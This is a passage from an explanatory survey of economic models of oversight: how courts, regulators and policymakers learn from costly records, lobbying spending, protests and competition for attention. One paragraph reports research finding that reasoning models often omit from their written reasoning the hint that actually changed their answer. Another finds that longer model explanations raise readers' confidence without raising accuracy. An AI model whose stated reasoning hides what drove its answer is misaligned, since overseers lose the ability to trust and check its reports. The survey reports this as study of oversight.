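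But the court gains little. At x = 4, the rules it upholds meet its standard only on average, so it does no better than if it refused them all, like the judge faced with the prosecutor's chosen test. If the court could insist on a record costing 9, only the rules it would pick itself would get through, but OSHA would then have to spend more than twice as much on paperwork for every good rule.

The argument also requires that an agency's enthusiasm for a rule be a sign that the court would favor it. If the agency wanted the rule for reasons the court disliked, a record that took great effort to compile would be a warning. Agencies with good rules must also be able to meet the court's demands. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a court struck down exposure limits for 428 workplace contaminants because OSHA had not explained the risk from each one, while conceding that OSHA lacked the resources to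 do so. A demand like that stops good and bad rules alike, so the court cannot use it to tell them apart.

### Visible work and hidden work

In Stephenson's basic model, the record does not improve the rule. Real agencies also do work that improves their rules, and an overseer sees only part of it. A court can see hearings, files and replies to objections, but not how sound the analysis was. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an overseer who observes the visible work, infers the hidden work, and can only accept or reject the rule.

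Some invented numbers that satisfy their assumptions show what happens. Let v be the agency's visible effort and h its hidden effort, with

quality of the rule = 8(√v + √h)

cost to the agency = (v + h)²

The agency cares about quality minus cost. Left alone, it divides its effort equally between visible and hidden work. Suppose an overseer prefers the status quo to any rule whose quality is below about 19.5. The agency then has to do enough visible work to convince her that the rule is that good. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, so the agency cuts back on hidden work as it adds visible work.

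| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 1 | 1 | 16 | 4 |
| Overseer requires 19.5 | 3.75 | 0.25 | 19.5 | 16 |
| Same total, divided equally | 2 | 2 | 22.6 | 16 |

Oversight has improved the rule, so the overseer is acting reasonably. But the agency has quadrupled its effort, and the same effort divided equally between the visible and hidden halves would have produced a much better rule. Both sides would prefer that, but they cannot agree to it unless the overseer can inspect some rules in depth at random, because she would otherwise have to take the agency's word for the hidden half.

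The agency never proposes some good rules. If the status quo is worth 5 to the agency, it will not propose a rule that leaves it with 19.5 − 16 = 3.5. Yet a rule made with 1.6 units of each kind of effort would have a quality of 20.2 and a cost of 10.2, and both the agency and the overseer would prefer it to the status quo.

This gives the agency a reason to be open about its work. If the overseer could see everything, the agency could satisfy her with about 1.5 units of each kind of effort, at a cost of 8.8 instead of 16. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson therefore have more confidence in expert overseers and easier ways for agencies to show their work than in laws that compel disclosure. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that the overseer cannot insist on more than she needs. If she could, an agency might fear that openness would raise her demands.

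Whether the public gains from such an overseer depends on what agency officials would otherwise do with their effort. If they would take more leisure, the public benefits from an overseer more hostile to regulation than the public is, unless the overseer is so hostile that the agency gives up. If they would do other useful work, and the main problem is that the agency wants rules the public does not, the public would do at least as well by abolishing either the oversight or the regulation.

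### Listening to him or watching what he does

An overseer who distrusts a decision-maker's explanations can still sometimes do better by not looking at its conduct, according to *Do Actions Speak Louder than Words?* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2014). In the paper's example, a Carbon Party governs first. It knows the state of climate science, θ, where a higher θ means that higher emissions are acceptable. It sets emissions and makes a statement about the science. A Green Party then takes office and sets emissions itself. In both periods the Green Party wants emissions of θ and the Carbon Party wants θ + b, and each party's loss is the square of the gap between actual emissions and the level it wants.

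If the Greens can commit to relying on the statement alone, the Carbon Party has no reason to use its emissions to mislead them. It therefore chooses θ + b, which gives the Greens a loss of b². Its statement is vague, for the reasons Crawford and Sobel gave, and the vagueness gives the Greens a loss of at most the variance of θ.

If the Greens will inspect past emissions, the Carbon Party pollutes more to make the science look more permissive than it is. In the equilibrium that is best for both parties, it sets emissions at θ + 2b. The Greens subtract 2b and learn θ exactly, but they have already lost 4b² to the extra pollution. With b = 10 and a standard deviation of 10 for θ, they lose 400 by inspecting and at most 200 by listening, but inspection is better when the parties disagree only slightly.

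The result is different when each side wants extra spending only while it is in charge. A manager may want a private jet for himself but, once he has retired with a block of shares, want his successor to be frugal. If he knows that the successor will study his spending, he has a reason to spend less so that conditions look lean. In the model, this exactly offsets his wish to overspend, and inspection gives the successor the best possible result. Anderlini and colleagues conclude that audits suit firms, where conflicts of this kind are common. In politics, where opponents disagree about every decision no matter who makes it, a promise not to inspect could be valuable, but few governments can make one credibly.

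### Explanations and acceptance

Experiments with AI advisers have tested whether explanations improve people's decisions or only make them more likely to agree. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave participants advice from AI systems about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging the tone of reviews and answering law school admission test questions. The advice improved participants' decisions. Adding explanations did not improve them further, but it made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was correct.

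Fok and Weld (2024) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Anyone can check a route drawn through a maze by tracing it, but a list of the words that most influenced a verdict on a review doesn't let the reader check the verdict. Unravelling depends on a similar distinction.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people the explanations that language models gave for their answers to test questions. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers, but the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Readers may have followed Stephenson's logic and taken a thorough case as a sign of something worth defending, even though lengthening the text took almost no effort.

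Government agencies can now lengthen their own explanations just as easily. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) warns that AI may make agencies' justifications look better without improving their decisions. He was answering the legal scholar Nick Caputo, who had argued that AI could open bureaucracy to scrutiny. Broughel objects that this argument assumes agencies display the reasoning they actually used. Caputo replies that legislators, courts and the public could use AI to examine the decisions directly. If they could, they would be able to check more of an agency's reasons, and the agency would gain less from reasons that only look as if they took effort to produce.

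AI systems' stated reasons can also leave out what drove an answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates for newer ones may differ. The researchers could detect the omissions, which a reader could not have spotted from the written reasoning alone, because they had asked each question with and without the hint and compared the answers. An overseer who can rerun a decision with one fact changed can make the same comparison, even if she cannot follow the explanation.

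## When does paying to be heard show that a claim is true?

An overseer who cannot check an advocate's reasons may still see what he spent to reach her. He may have hired lobbyists, run a campaign or given up a day's pay to march. Stephenson's court learned something from an agency's expensive record because it had some idea why the agency would go to that expense. To learn from any other advocate's spending, an overseer needs to know how much the advocate would gain from persuading her if his claim were true, and how much if it were false.

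### A price that only honest groups will pay

Potters and van Winden tested their 1992 model of lobbying in *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (2000). In the model, an interest group wants an overseer to grant a request, and only the group knows whether the request is justified. The group can pay a fixed cost to send her a message, and it gains more from having the request granted if the request is justified.

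Suppose an overseer receives 120 requests, of which 40 are justified. She wants to grant a request only if it is at least 50% likely to be justified, so without further information she would refuse them all. A group with a justified request (an honest group) gains 10 if she grants it, and a dishonest group gains 4.

If a message costs 6, honest groups pay and dishonest ones do not, so the overseer can grant exactly the requests that come with a message. If it costs 12, nobody pays. If it costs 3, all 120 groups would pay if she granted every paid request, and most of the requests she granted would be unjustified. If she refused every paid request, nobody would pay. In equilibrium, all the honest groups and half of the dishonest ones pay, so a paid request is equally likely to be justified or unjustified. She grants three quarters of the paid requests. A dishonest group then expects to gain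 3/4 × 4 = 3, which equals the cost of the message, so it does equally well whether or not it pays.

| Cost of a message | Honest groups that pay | Dishonest groups that pay | Requests granted | Correct decisions out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

When lobbying costs 3, the overseer responds to it, but she is right no more often than if she had refused everyone. Honest groups would also prefer a higher price. At 3, each has a 3/4 chance of winning 10, so its expected gain is 3/4 × 10 − 3 = 4.5. If the price were just above 4, dishonest groups would drop out, and an honest group would be sure to succeed and would gain nearly 6.

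In this model, the overseer learns from the fact that a group paid but not from the wording of its message, because a group that has paid can write whatever it likes at no extra cost.

If the overseer starts out inclined to say yes, there can be several equilibria. Suppose 80 of the 120 requests are justified and a message costs 6. In one equilibrium, nobody pays and she grants every request. In another, every honest group pays because she would take silence as an admission that the request is unjustified. Weinreb and Ricart-Huguet (2014), in *A correction to Potters and van Winden (1992)*, proved that a partly informative equilibrium also exists in such cases. With these numbers, half the honest groups pay, and she grants two fifths of the requests that arrive without a message. So a price that separates honest from dishonest groups when the overseer is sceptical may not do so when she is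 sympathetic.

### Paid messages in the laboratory

Potters and van Winden's subjects were 142 students and 30 professionals, mostly in public affairs and public relations. The advocate saw a disk that was black with probability 1/3 and otherwise white. He always wanted the overseer to yield, but yielding paid her only if the disk was black. He could send her a message, which cost him half a guilder in some sessions and one and a half in others. An advocate with a white disk gained two guilders if she yielded, so in theory she should have yielded to a quarter of the cheaper messages and three quarters of the more expensive ones.

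Overseers yielded 7 percent of the time when they received no message, 27 percent when they received a cheap one, and 52 percent when they received an expensive one. Advocates with a black disk paid 73 percent of the time. Those with a white disk paid 54 percent of the time when messages were cheap and 37 percent when they were expensive, although theory predicts 25 percent in both cases.

At those rates, the disk was black for about 40 percent of the cheap messages and half of the expensive ones. Given the payoffs, yielding was worthwhile only if the disk had at least a two-thirds chance of being black, so overseers would have earned more on average by refusing every message. They were right to treat an expensive message as better evidence than a cheap one, but they gave both too much weight.

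Lobbyists' professional codes forbid them to mislead, and the professionals revealed more than the students. They paid to report a black disk 87 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for students. But they also paid 46 percent of the time when the disk was white, the same as the students. One in five professionals followed the code exactly, always paying when the disk was black and never when it was white, compared with 4 percent of students.

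### When a false claim is worth more

The model depends on honest groups having more to gain than dishonest ones, which is often untrue. A manufacturer whose product is dangerous may lose its whole market if a regulator finds out, while one with a safe product may lose only the cost of a warning label. The first manufacturer then has more reason to pay for a campaign saying that its product is safe.

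Suppose the gains are reversed, so that a dishonest group gains 4 + 6 = 10 and an honest one only 4. At a cost of 6, only dishonest groups would consider paying. An overseer who knew this would treat payment as a sign of dishonesty, so nobody would pay. If she still believed that honest groups had more at stake, she would grant all 80 unjustified requests and refuse all 40 justified ones.

If groups with true claims and groups with false claims both gain 10 from being believed, spending shows how much they care but not who is right, unless the overseer sometimes checks. In Rasmusen's *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information* (1993), a politician can pay to verify a lobbyist's claim, and the lobbyist has no incentive to be truthful if she never does. Suppose a message costs 6 and she investigates half of them. A false claim then succeeds half the time, so sending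 it brings in 5 on average, less than it costs. A true claim survives investigation and earns the group a profit of 4. If messages were free, she would have to investigate every one to deter false claims completely. At a cost of 6, investigating slightly more than 40 percent is enough. But she has to keep investigating, and she has little reason to once nobody lies.

### Burning money

In the models so far, a message has a fixed price. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) lets the advocate decide how much to spend. It extends Crawford and Sobel's game so that he can destroy money in front of the overseer as well as talk.

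Take the earlier example, in which the right figure is ω and his bias, b, is 1/20. She can learn ω exactly if he burns

m(ω) = 2bω = ω/10

An advocate whose true figure is 0.40 burns 0.040. If he burned 0.045, the overseer would choose 0.45, which is exactly what he wants. This would reduce his loss from her choice by 0.0025, but he would burn an extra 0.005, so he does not exaggerate.

When the advocate burns money to prove his figure, his average loss, including the money, is 0.0525, compared with 0.018 when he uses free messages that convey three ranges. The overseer's average loss falls by only 0.016, about half as much as his rises. Even an advocate whose figure is 0.99 does slightly better by sending the free message "high" than by burning enough money to prove it.

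De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011), in *Money talks?*, describe a range of equilibria between those that use only words and one in which money reveals everything. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem. He also proved that if words would have no influence without the option of burning money, adding that option can't make them influential. So once an advocate's bias is too large for words to influence the overseer, she could learn only from the money burned.

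In an experiment with 220 people, de Haan and colleagues set the advocate's bias at 10, 20 or 40 percent of the scale. Advocates mostly exaggerated the true number in their free messages. They burned money mainly when their bias was large and the true number was high, and even then they burned much less than they needed to reveal the number fully. Advocates who burned more money exaggerated less, and overseers trusted them more. Burning money raised the advocate's earnings only when the true number was high.

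Burned money is informative in this game because, when the true value is 0.2, the advocate wants the overseer to choose 0.25, not 0.9. Many real advocates want as much as they can get, whatever the truth, and would pay the same amount to get 0.9 whether or not it was the true value.

### Counting a crowd

People who march or write letters also give up time and effort to be heard, though only a little each. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) asks what a political leader can learn from the size of a protest. Extremists turn out whatever they privately know, because they want the policy changed regardless. Some people stay at home, hoping the leader will decide in their favour without hearing from them. Others barely care about the outcome and don't find protest worth the trouble. The leader learns only from moderates who care enough to act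 and who act because of what they know.

The leader therefore subtracts the number of extremists she expects from the turnout and changes the policy if enough marchers remain. Suppose 5,000 people march against a policy, and she would abandon it if at least 2,500 of them were moderates. If she expects 2,000 extremists, she infers that 3,000 moderates marched and abandons the policy. If she expects 4,000 extremists, she infers that only 1,000 moderates marched and keeps it.

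Lohmann (1995), in *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, considers people who demonstrate for and against the status quo. She argues that the more active side gains no systematic advantage, because a rational policymaker knows that the two sides have different reasons to turn out and allows for this. She is responding to the usual worry that policy will favour whichever side can more easily get people to turn out.

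Suppose a council is considering a bypass. Among residents who have good reason to oppose it, 40 percent will come to a meeting, because the road would run past their houses. Among those who have good reason to support it, only 5 percent will come, because each would save just a few minutes a day. At the meeting, 240 people speak against the road and 40 speak for it. The council should estimate

opponents: 240 / 0.40 = 600

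supporters: 40 / 0.05 = 800

and conclude that the quieter side is larger. If it assumed that supporters turned out at the same rate as opponents, it would estimate that there were only 100 of them.

A council that does the calculation correctly would be right on average, but it would know much less about the number of supporters, who were less likely to attend. Chance variation in who attends would typically move its estimate of opponents by about 30 and its estimate of supporters by more than 120.

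The correction also requires the council to know the turnout rates. If the road's backers secretly paid for buses and raised their side's turnout to 30 percent, the council would overestimate the number of supporters sixfold. It would make a similar mistake if it took AI-written letters for ones that residents had spent an evening writing. The people who turn up must also have information of their own rather than all repeating one leaflet. Finally, the council must want the right answer. A councillor who fears the 240 angry people in the room may vote with them even after doing the arithmetic correctly.

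Lohmann found support for the signalling account in a study of demonstrations for and against the Gulf War in San Francisco and Kansas City in early 1991. This is evidence that turnout carries information, but a study of two cities during one war can't show whether officials in general make the right correction.

### Selling attention to the highest bidder

Cotton (2015), in *Competing for Attention*, argues that selling access to politicians can lead to the best possible policy. Common Cause, an American group that campaigns for limits on political money, holds that access should never be for sale. In Cotton's basic model, a policymaker has several proposals and time to examine only one before choosing one to adopt. Each proposal has an interest group behind it that knows its quality. The groups make contributions, which they don't get back, and she examines the proposal of whichever group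 gave most. The model takes the proposals as given, although limited attention can also change which ones advocates bring forward.

Suppose there are three groups, winning is worth 10 to each, and the quality of each proposal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, a group whose proposal has quality q contributes 5q². The policymaker examines the top contributor's proposal and works out the quality of the other two from what their groups paid. She then adopts the best of the three.

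A group with a proposal of quality 0.9 contributes 4.05. It wins if both rivals' proposals are worse, which has probability 0.81, so its expected profit is 8.1 − 4.05 = 4.05. If it contributed 5, the overseer would certainly examine its proposal and see that the quality was only 0.9. Its chance of winning would still be 0.81, so its expected profit would fall to 3.1. If it contributed only 1.25, its proposal would appear to have quality 0.5 and would win a quarter of the time, for an expected profit of 1.25.

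The policymaker never learns anything new from the examination, because she can already infer everything from the contributions. But if she stopped examining proposals, every group would want to contribute as if its proposal were perfect. She could then infer nothing from the contributions, and in equilibrium no group would contribute. As in Rasmusen's model, she has to be willing to examine a proposal even when she expects to find nothing wrong.

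Cotton's conclusion also requires the policymaker to know how much each group has at stake. Suppose winning is worth only 4 to one of the groups in the example. Each unit it contributes, up to the amount that matches its proposal's quality, raises its chance of winning by a fifth. That is worth 0.8, less than the unit itself, so the group contributes nothing even if its proposal is the best of the three. If the policymaker knows that this group has less at stake, she can count each of its units as 2.5. Cotton shows that such handicaps let her choose the best proposal, while rich groups pay more but win no more often. If stakes are hidden, he expects that she will not know whether a large contribution reflects a good proposal or a rich group, and will be sure only of the proposals she has examined.

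If spending is capped, every group with a good enough proposal gives the maximum, so the overseer cannot rank those proposals. The groups must also know how good their own proposals are, since their contributions cannot reveal more than they know.

The policymaker in Cotton's model can also value the money she receives. When all groups have the same stake, there is an equilibrium in which she still adopts the best proposal and the groups' contributions add up, on average, to the full value of winning, so she has no reason to sell the decision. When stakes differ, she could sometimes collect more by selling decisions, so the public has to rely on her caring enough about policy not to do so.

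### A judge who takes evidence at face value

Unlike the overseers in these models, the judge in *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) does not ask why an advocate spent what he did. Two sides spend money to produce evidence, and she applies Bayes' rule to what they show her, without knowing how much either side spent or trying to work it out. Skaperdas and Vaidya think this describes judges and juries best. They also consider it a fair approximation for voters and consumers, citing psychological research suggesting that people seldom think through who might have produced a message and why.

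Suppose the truth is on side 1, and this makes its evidence easier to find. If the sides spent equal amounts, the evidence would favour side 1 by 0.7 to 0.3. The judge begins with no preference, and the strength of each side's evidence is proportional to its spending. If the sides spend R₁ and R₂, side 1 wins with probability

P₁ = 0.7R₁ / (0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂)

This formula holds if she chooses each side with probability equal to her belief that it is right. It also holds if she always picks the side she thinks more likely to be right, provided the two sides do not know her initial leaning and consider every possible leaning equally likely.

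Now suppose that winning is worth 10 to side 1 and 40 to side 2. Each side spends until one more unit of money would add only one unit to its expected winnings. Payoffs of this kind appear in Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contested Persuasion*, which applies the model to lobbying. Here they give

10 × 0.21R₂ / (0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂)² = 1

40 × 0.21R₁ / (0.7R₁ + 0.3R₂)² = 1

Dividing one equation by the other gives R₂ = 4R₁, so spending is proportional to stakes. Side 1 spends about 2.3 and side 2 about 9.3, and

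P₁ = 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 4) = 0.7 / 1.9 ≈ 0.37

Side 1 is right and would win 70 percent of the time if the stakes were equal. With a quarter of its opponent's stake, it wins 37 percent of the time. If both sides doubled their spending, its chances would not change and the extra money would be wasted.

Better scrutiny of evidence would help side 1. If equal spending produced evidence that favoured the truth by 0.8 to 0.2, the two sides would be equally likely to win. At 0.9 to 0.1, side 1 would win 69 percent of the time. Skaperdas and Vaidya suggest that independent, well-funded news media can improve these odds.

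The judge errs by not allowing for each side's stakes. Lohmann's policymaker knows how readily each side turns out, and Cotton's knows what each group stands to gain, so both can separate the effect of wanting to win from the effect of being right. In the contest, the evidence favours side 2 by 1.2 to 0.7. If the judge learned that side 2 had spent four times as much as side 1, she could divide side 2's evidence by four and see that side 1 had the better case, by 0.7 to 0.3. The sides would then have less reason to spend so much.

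An overseer who knows that rich advocates spend more, but not how rich these advocates are, can avoid favouring the rich on average by giving less weight to everyone's spending. But she then also learns less from an advocate who spent heavily because he was right. To do better, she needs independent information about what each side stands to gain, or enough time to check some of the claims herself.

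## How does limited attention change which advocates succeed?

An overseer who spends an hour checking one advocate's claim cannot spend that hour on another's. Advocates therefore compete over what she examines as well as what she believes. An advocate can succeed because she examined his case and never reached his rival's, even if everything he told her was true.

### Two ways to model a busy overseer

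The simpler approach caps the number of matters the overseer can examine, as in Cotton's contest, where the policymaker had time for one proposal. The overseer learns everything about the matters she examines and nothing about the rest, so an advocate can get a matter examined only by displacing another advocate's.

In the second approach, rational inattention, the overseer can look into anything as roughly or as closely as she likes, but each reduction in her uncertainty takes effort. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) traces the approach to the economist Christopher Sims, whose first version instead capped the total amount of information the overseer could take in.

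Take the benefits office that issued 100 denials, 20 of them wrong. Suppose a correct ruling is worth 1 to the overseer and a mistaken one 0, and let λ be the price of a unit of information. In the standard version of the model, she looks into each file until the odds that her ruling is correct are

e^(1/λ) to 1

When λ is about 0.455, the odds are 9 to 1. On average she overturns 12.5 denials and upholds 87.5, and 90 percent of the rulings in each group are correct. She therefore corrects about 11 of the 20 wrong denials.

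If the overseer is already more than 90 percent sure of the right ruling (odds of 9 to 1), examining the file is not worth the effort. In the earlier example, a complaint raised the chance that a denial was wrong to 67 percent, and silence lowered it to 5 percent. She would therefore examine the files that drew complaints and uphold the other denials without opening the files, though she could open them. If correct rulings were worth twice as much to her, she would need odds of 81 to 1 to skip a file, so she would examine the silent files too. If they were worth half as much, odds of 3 to 1 would be enough, and without complaints to guide her she would open none of the 100 files.

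### True evidence about a lesser issue

Cotton and Dellis (2015), in *Informational lobbying and agenda distortion*, examine what happens when lobbying changes which issues a policymaker studies. In their model, lobbyists cannot lie, hide evidence or give the policymaker money. She wants the same policies as the public, but she has to use her own resources to do research.

Suppose an overseer has time to carry out one reform. She could study issue A and design a reform worth 5 to the public, but she counts the effort as a loss of 1.5. Without lobbying she does the work, because a net gain of 3.5 is better than nothing. If a lobby hands her a finished reform on issue B, with proof that it is worth 4, she takes it because 4 is more than 3.5. The public then gets 1 less than it would have without the lobbying.

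Cotton and Dellis show that this can happen even when the overseer does not know whether either reform would help. In their example, the right policy is worth 3 on a major issue and 1 on a minor one. Each reform has a 40 percent chance of being an improvement, and researching an issue reduces her payoff by 1. On her own, she researches the major issue and ignores the minor one.

A lobby for the minor reform then pays for research and shows her the result. If the minor reform would help, she adopts it without studying the major issue. Switching to a good major reform would gain only 3 − 1 = 2, and a 40 percent chance of 2 is worth 0.8, less than the cost of studying the major issue. If the minor reform would not help, a good major reform would gain the full 3. A 40 percent chance of that is worth 1.2, so she studies the major issue as before. The table compares her choice with the best single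 reform available.

| Reforms that would help | Cases out of 25 | Public's loss without lobbying | Public's loss with lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Major only | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Minor only | 6 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 0 |
| Neither | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Lobbying reduces her mistakes from six to four, but the remaining ones are twice as costly. She is better informed and makes worse policy.

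The lobby for the major reform could prevent this by paying for its own research, but that would cost a third of what winning is worth to it. If it stays quiet, there is still a 24 percent chance that the minor reform will fail and the overseer's own research will then favour the major one. Paying for research would raise the lobby's chance of winning to 40 percent, and that gain of 16 percentage points is worth less to it than the research would cost.

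Lobbying can also leave an overseer less informed. Suppose two issues are equally important, the first reform has a 70 percent chance of being good and the second 50 percent, and studying a reform costs her a third of what a correct policy is worth. Without lobbying, she studies the first reform and, if it is bad, the second. If a lobby shows her first that the second is bad, she adopts the first without studying it, because a 30 percent chance of avoiding a mistake is worth less than the research costs. In 15 cases out of 100, both reforms are bad and she adopts the first, which she would have studied and rejected without the lobbying.

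Both results hold only if the overseer can carry out just one reform and could have done her own research. If she would have learned nothing without the lobby, its truthful evidence cannot make her worse off. Cotton and Dellis cite the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues, who found that the most active American interest groups do not work on the issues the public considers most important. This finding fits the model, but it does not show that the groups' evidence displaced anyone's research.

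### Why a charge on letters can help the people who write them

Each letter an advocate sends the overseer makes her less likely to read other advocates' letters, and he has no reason to take this into account. Anderson and de Palma (2003), in *Information Congestion*, treat attention as common property that senders overuse, as fishing boats overuse a shared stock of fish.

Suppose 100 advocates would like to write to an overseer who reads 20 letters, chosen at random because she can't tell what is in them until she opens them. The advocates' gains from being read are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a letter costs 0.5 to send. If the n advocates with the most to gain write, the last of them gains 10 − n/10 from being read. Advocates keep joining until that gain, multiplied by the chance of being read, only just covers the cost:

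(20/n) × (10 − n/10) = 0.5

Of the 100 advocates, 80 write to the overseer, who reads 20 letters, so each letter has a one in four chance of being read. If she charges 1.5 per letter, only 50 advocates write, and the chance rises to two in five. The 20 letters she reads are then worth 150 to the advocates who wrote them, up from 120, and total spending on writing, excluding the charge, falls from 40 to 25. If she divides the 75 she collects equally among all 100 advocates, everyone gains except the advocate for whom writing is barely worth the charge, who breaks even. If she keeps the money, no advocate gains.

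A charge can benefit senders without a refund if they know who wants to hear from them. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, considers many receivers, each of more interest to some senders than to others. Suppose there are two advocates and two overseers, and each overseer has time for one letter. Being read is worth 10 to an advocate if the overseer handles his subject and 2 if she does not. When letters are free, both advocates write to both overseers, and each expects a gain of 5 + 1 = 6. With a charge of 2 per letter, each writes only to the overseer who handles his subject and gains 10 − 2 = 8. But if they could not tell the overseers apart, they would still write to both, and the charge would cut each advocate's expected gain from 6 to 2.

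Whether charging advocates to write helps the overseer depends on who stops writing. If the advocates with the most to gain also raise the matters she most needs to hear about, the charge improves the average letter, and in Anderson and de Palma's model she then reads more letters. If the advocates with the most to gain are manufacturers hiding dangerous products, the charge makes the average letter worse. If so few people write that she already reads everything, a small subsidy would do more good than a charge.

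According to *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013), an overseer benefits at first when advocates can reach her more easily, because she hears more proposals. Then weaker proposals arrive too, and she has to sort through them. Eventually sorting takes more effort than it is worth, so she picks at random and learns less than when fewer people could reach her.

### Advocates who want to use up her time

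A single advocate may overload the overseer on purpose. Persson considers an advocate whose proposal the overseer is already inclined to approve. Further study could only turn her against it, so he will spend resources to interest her in another topic, even one in which he has no stake. If the law requires him to disclose an unfavorable fact, he can surround it with trivial ones. He can also divide the proposal into so many parts that what she has time to understand would not change her decision.

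Other sources only want to hold the listener's attention for as long as possible. The main example in *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) is a platform that shows advertisements while people wait for information. They can leave at any time, so the platform has to make staying worthwhile.

Suppose an overseer thinks a proposal is 80 percent likely to be sound. She gains 1 point from a correct decision and nothing from a wrong one, and she loses 0.05 points for each minute she listens. If she decided now, she would be right 80 percent of the time. Learning the truth would therefore raise her expected gain by 0.2 points, which justifies at most four minutes of listening.

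After one minute, the source reveals the truth with probability 81 percent if the proposal is sound and 25 percent if it is not. If she hears nothing, she should now think it only 50 percent likely to be sound:

(0.8 × 0.19) / (0.8 × 0.19 + 0.2 × 0.75) ≈ 0.5

Learning the truth is now worth 0.5 to her, the same as ten minutes of her time. From then on, the source has a 10 percent chance of giving her the answer in each minute. She therefore always expects to wait ten more minutes, and staying is as good as leaving however long she has already waited. Over both stages she listens for four minutes on average, which is what the truth was worth to her at the start.

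Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a source can produce any achievable pattern of listening times with messages after which the listener either knows the whole truth and leaves, or stays and is at least as uncertain as before. If the source values only her attention, she gains nothing on net from listening. She still decides this case correctly, so the harm to an overseer would come from the other files she did not open. The source in the model also controls everything she can learn about the question, and a rival willing to answer immediately would end its control over her attention.

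### Being noticed

So far, the overseer has chosen where to look, which psychologists call top-down attention. Attention is bottom-up when a stimulus attracts it, whether or not the stimulus serves the person's goals. A stimulus that does this is salient, because it contrasts with its surroundings, is surprising or is prominent. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022), in *Salience*, give the example of a red jacket at a party where everyone else is in a black tuxedo.

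In models of salience, people give too much weight to the salient features of a choice and too little to the others. Suppose an overseer can fund one of two safety programmes. The first has benefits of 100 and costs of 70, and the second has benefits of 80 and costs of 45, so the second has the higher net benefit, 35 against 30. The first programme's advocate shows the overseer photographs of the people it would save. If this leads the overseer to give costs only 70 percent of their proper weight, she values the first at 100 − 49 = 51 and the second at 80 − 31.5 = 48.5. She therefore chooses the first, even though the photographs are genuine and she knows both costs exactly.

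A rationally inattentive overseer also makes mistakes, but she would favour the photographed programme only if the photographs were informative. An overseer whose attention is drawn to salient features can favour it every time, even if they are not. Experience helps in some settings. For example, Bordalo and colleagues note that someone appearing on the pavement rarely distracts an experienced driver.

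They also cite a study of Donald Trump's tweets during Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Bad news from the investigation prompted provocative tweets about unrelated subjects such as China and immigration, and even left-leaning news outlets turned to those subjects. This is Persson's tactic of offering another topic, and salience makes it more effective.

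Advocates might also take extreme positions to be noticed. If people ignore small differences between politicians, politicians seem to have a reason to exaggerate them. Hu and Li (2018), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that this account is incomplete. In their model, each candidate can be one of several types, such as moderate or radical, and it takes voters attention to find out what he proposes. Extremism here means the gap between the policies that different types of the same candidate would propose, rather than the gap between the two candidates.

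Under their assumptions, when following a contest takes more effort, each candidate's chance of winning stays the same, so no candidate has a reason to change what they propose. But where a moderate and a radical would propose nearly the same thing, voters no longer find it worthwhile to check which one they are facing. They still follow contests where the proposals would differ widely, and these may be the only contests that survive if the news media need an audience to stay in business.

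An overseer in a similar position might hear mostly from extreme advocates because she has stopped noticing the moderate ones, even if nobody exaggerates. But Hu and Li's opening example better fits the simpler account, in which advocates do exaggerate. In the 1790s, Alexander Hamilton and James Madison founded partisan newspapers that overstated their positions to rouse the public.

### Dividing the floor between rivals

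An overseer can respond to loud advocates by deciding in advance how much space each side gets. Cao and Sun (2026) show in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* that giving opponents equal space can mislead readers even when everything the opponents publish is true.

Suppose two research groups each have 100 genuine estimates of a policy's effect, of which 20 are 9 and 80 are 4, so the true average is 5. One group wants readers to think the effect is large, and the other wants them to think it is small. Readers average whatever they see. If each group can choose which estimates fill half the space, the first shows only 9s, the second shows only 4s, and readers conclude that the effect is 6.5.

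Now suppose the overseer gives every study its own slot before anyone knows the results, and leaves the slot empty if the group withholds the study. The first group publishes its 20 high estimates and the second its 80 low ones. Readers see an average of

(20 × 9 + 80 × 4) / 100 = 5

Readers get the right answer because the second group appears four times as often as the first. High estimates are rare, and the first group can no longer compensate by giving them the space allotted for its other studies.

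When results vary more smoothly, giving one group a larger share of the space makes it more selective, so it publishes a smaller fraction of its studies, with a higher average. Cao and Sun find that equal shares lead to the right answer if both groups draw on the same kind of evidence and have many studies. If their evidence differs, the correct division can depend on the fact in dispute, in which case no division fixed in advance will always work.

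The method depends on readers not asking what is missing, because a reader as suspicious as Milgrom's buyer would treat an empty slot as an unfavourable result. The overseer also has to stop the groups from adding new studies or splitting one result across several slots.

### When a busy overseer gets better evidence

Limited attention can also make advocates more open, because an overseer will read evidence only if it is worth her time. The prosecutor's chosen investigation incriminated 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, so the judge gained nothing from it. If reading it took any effort, she would not read it and would acquit everyone.

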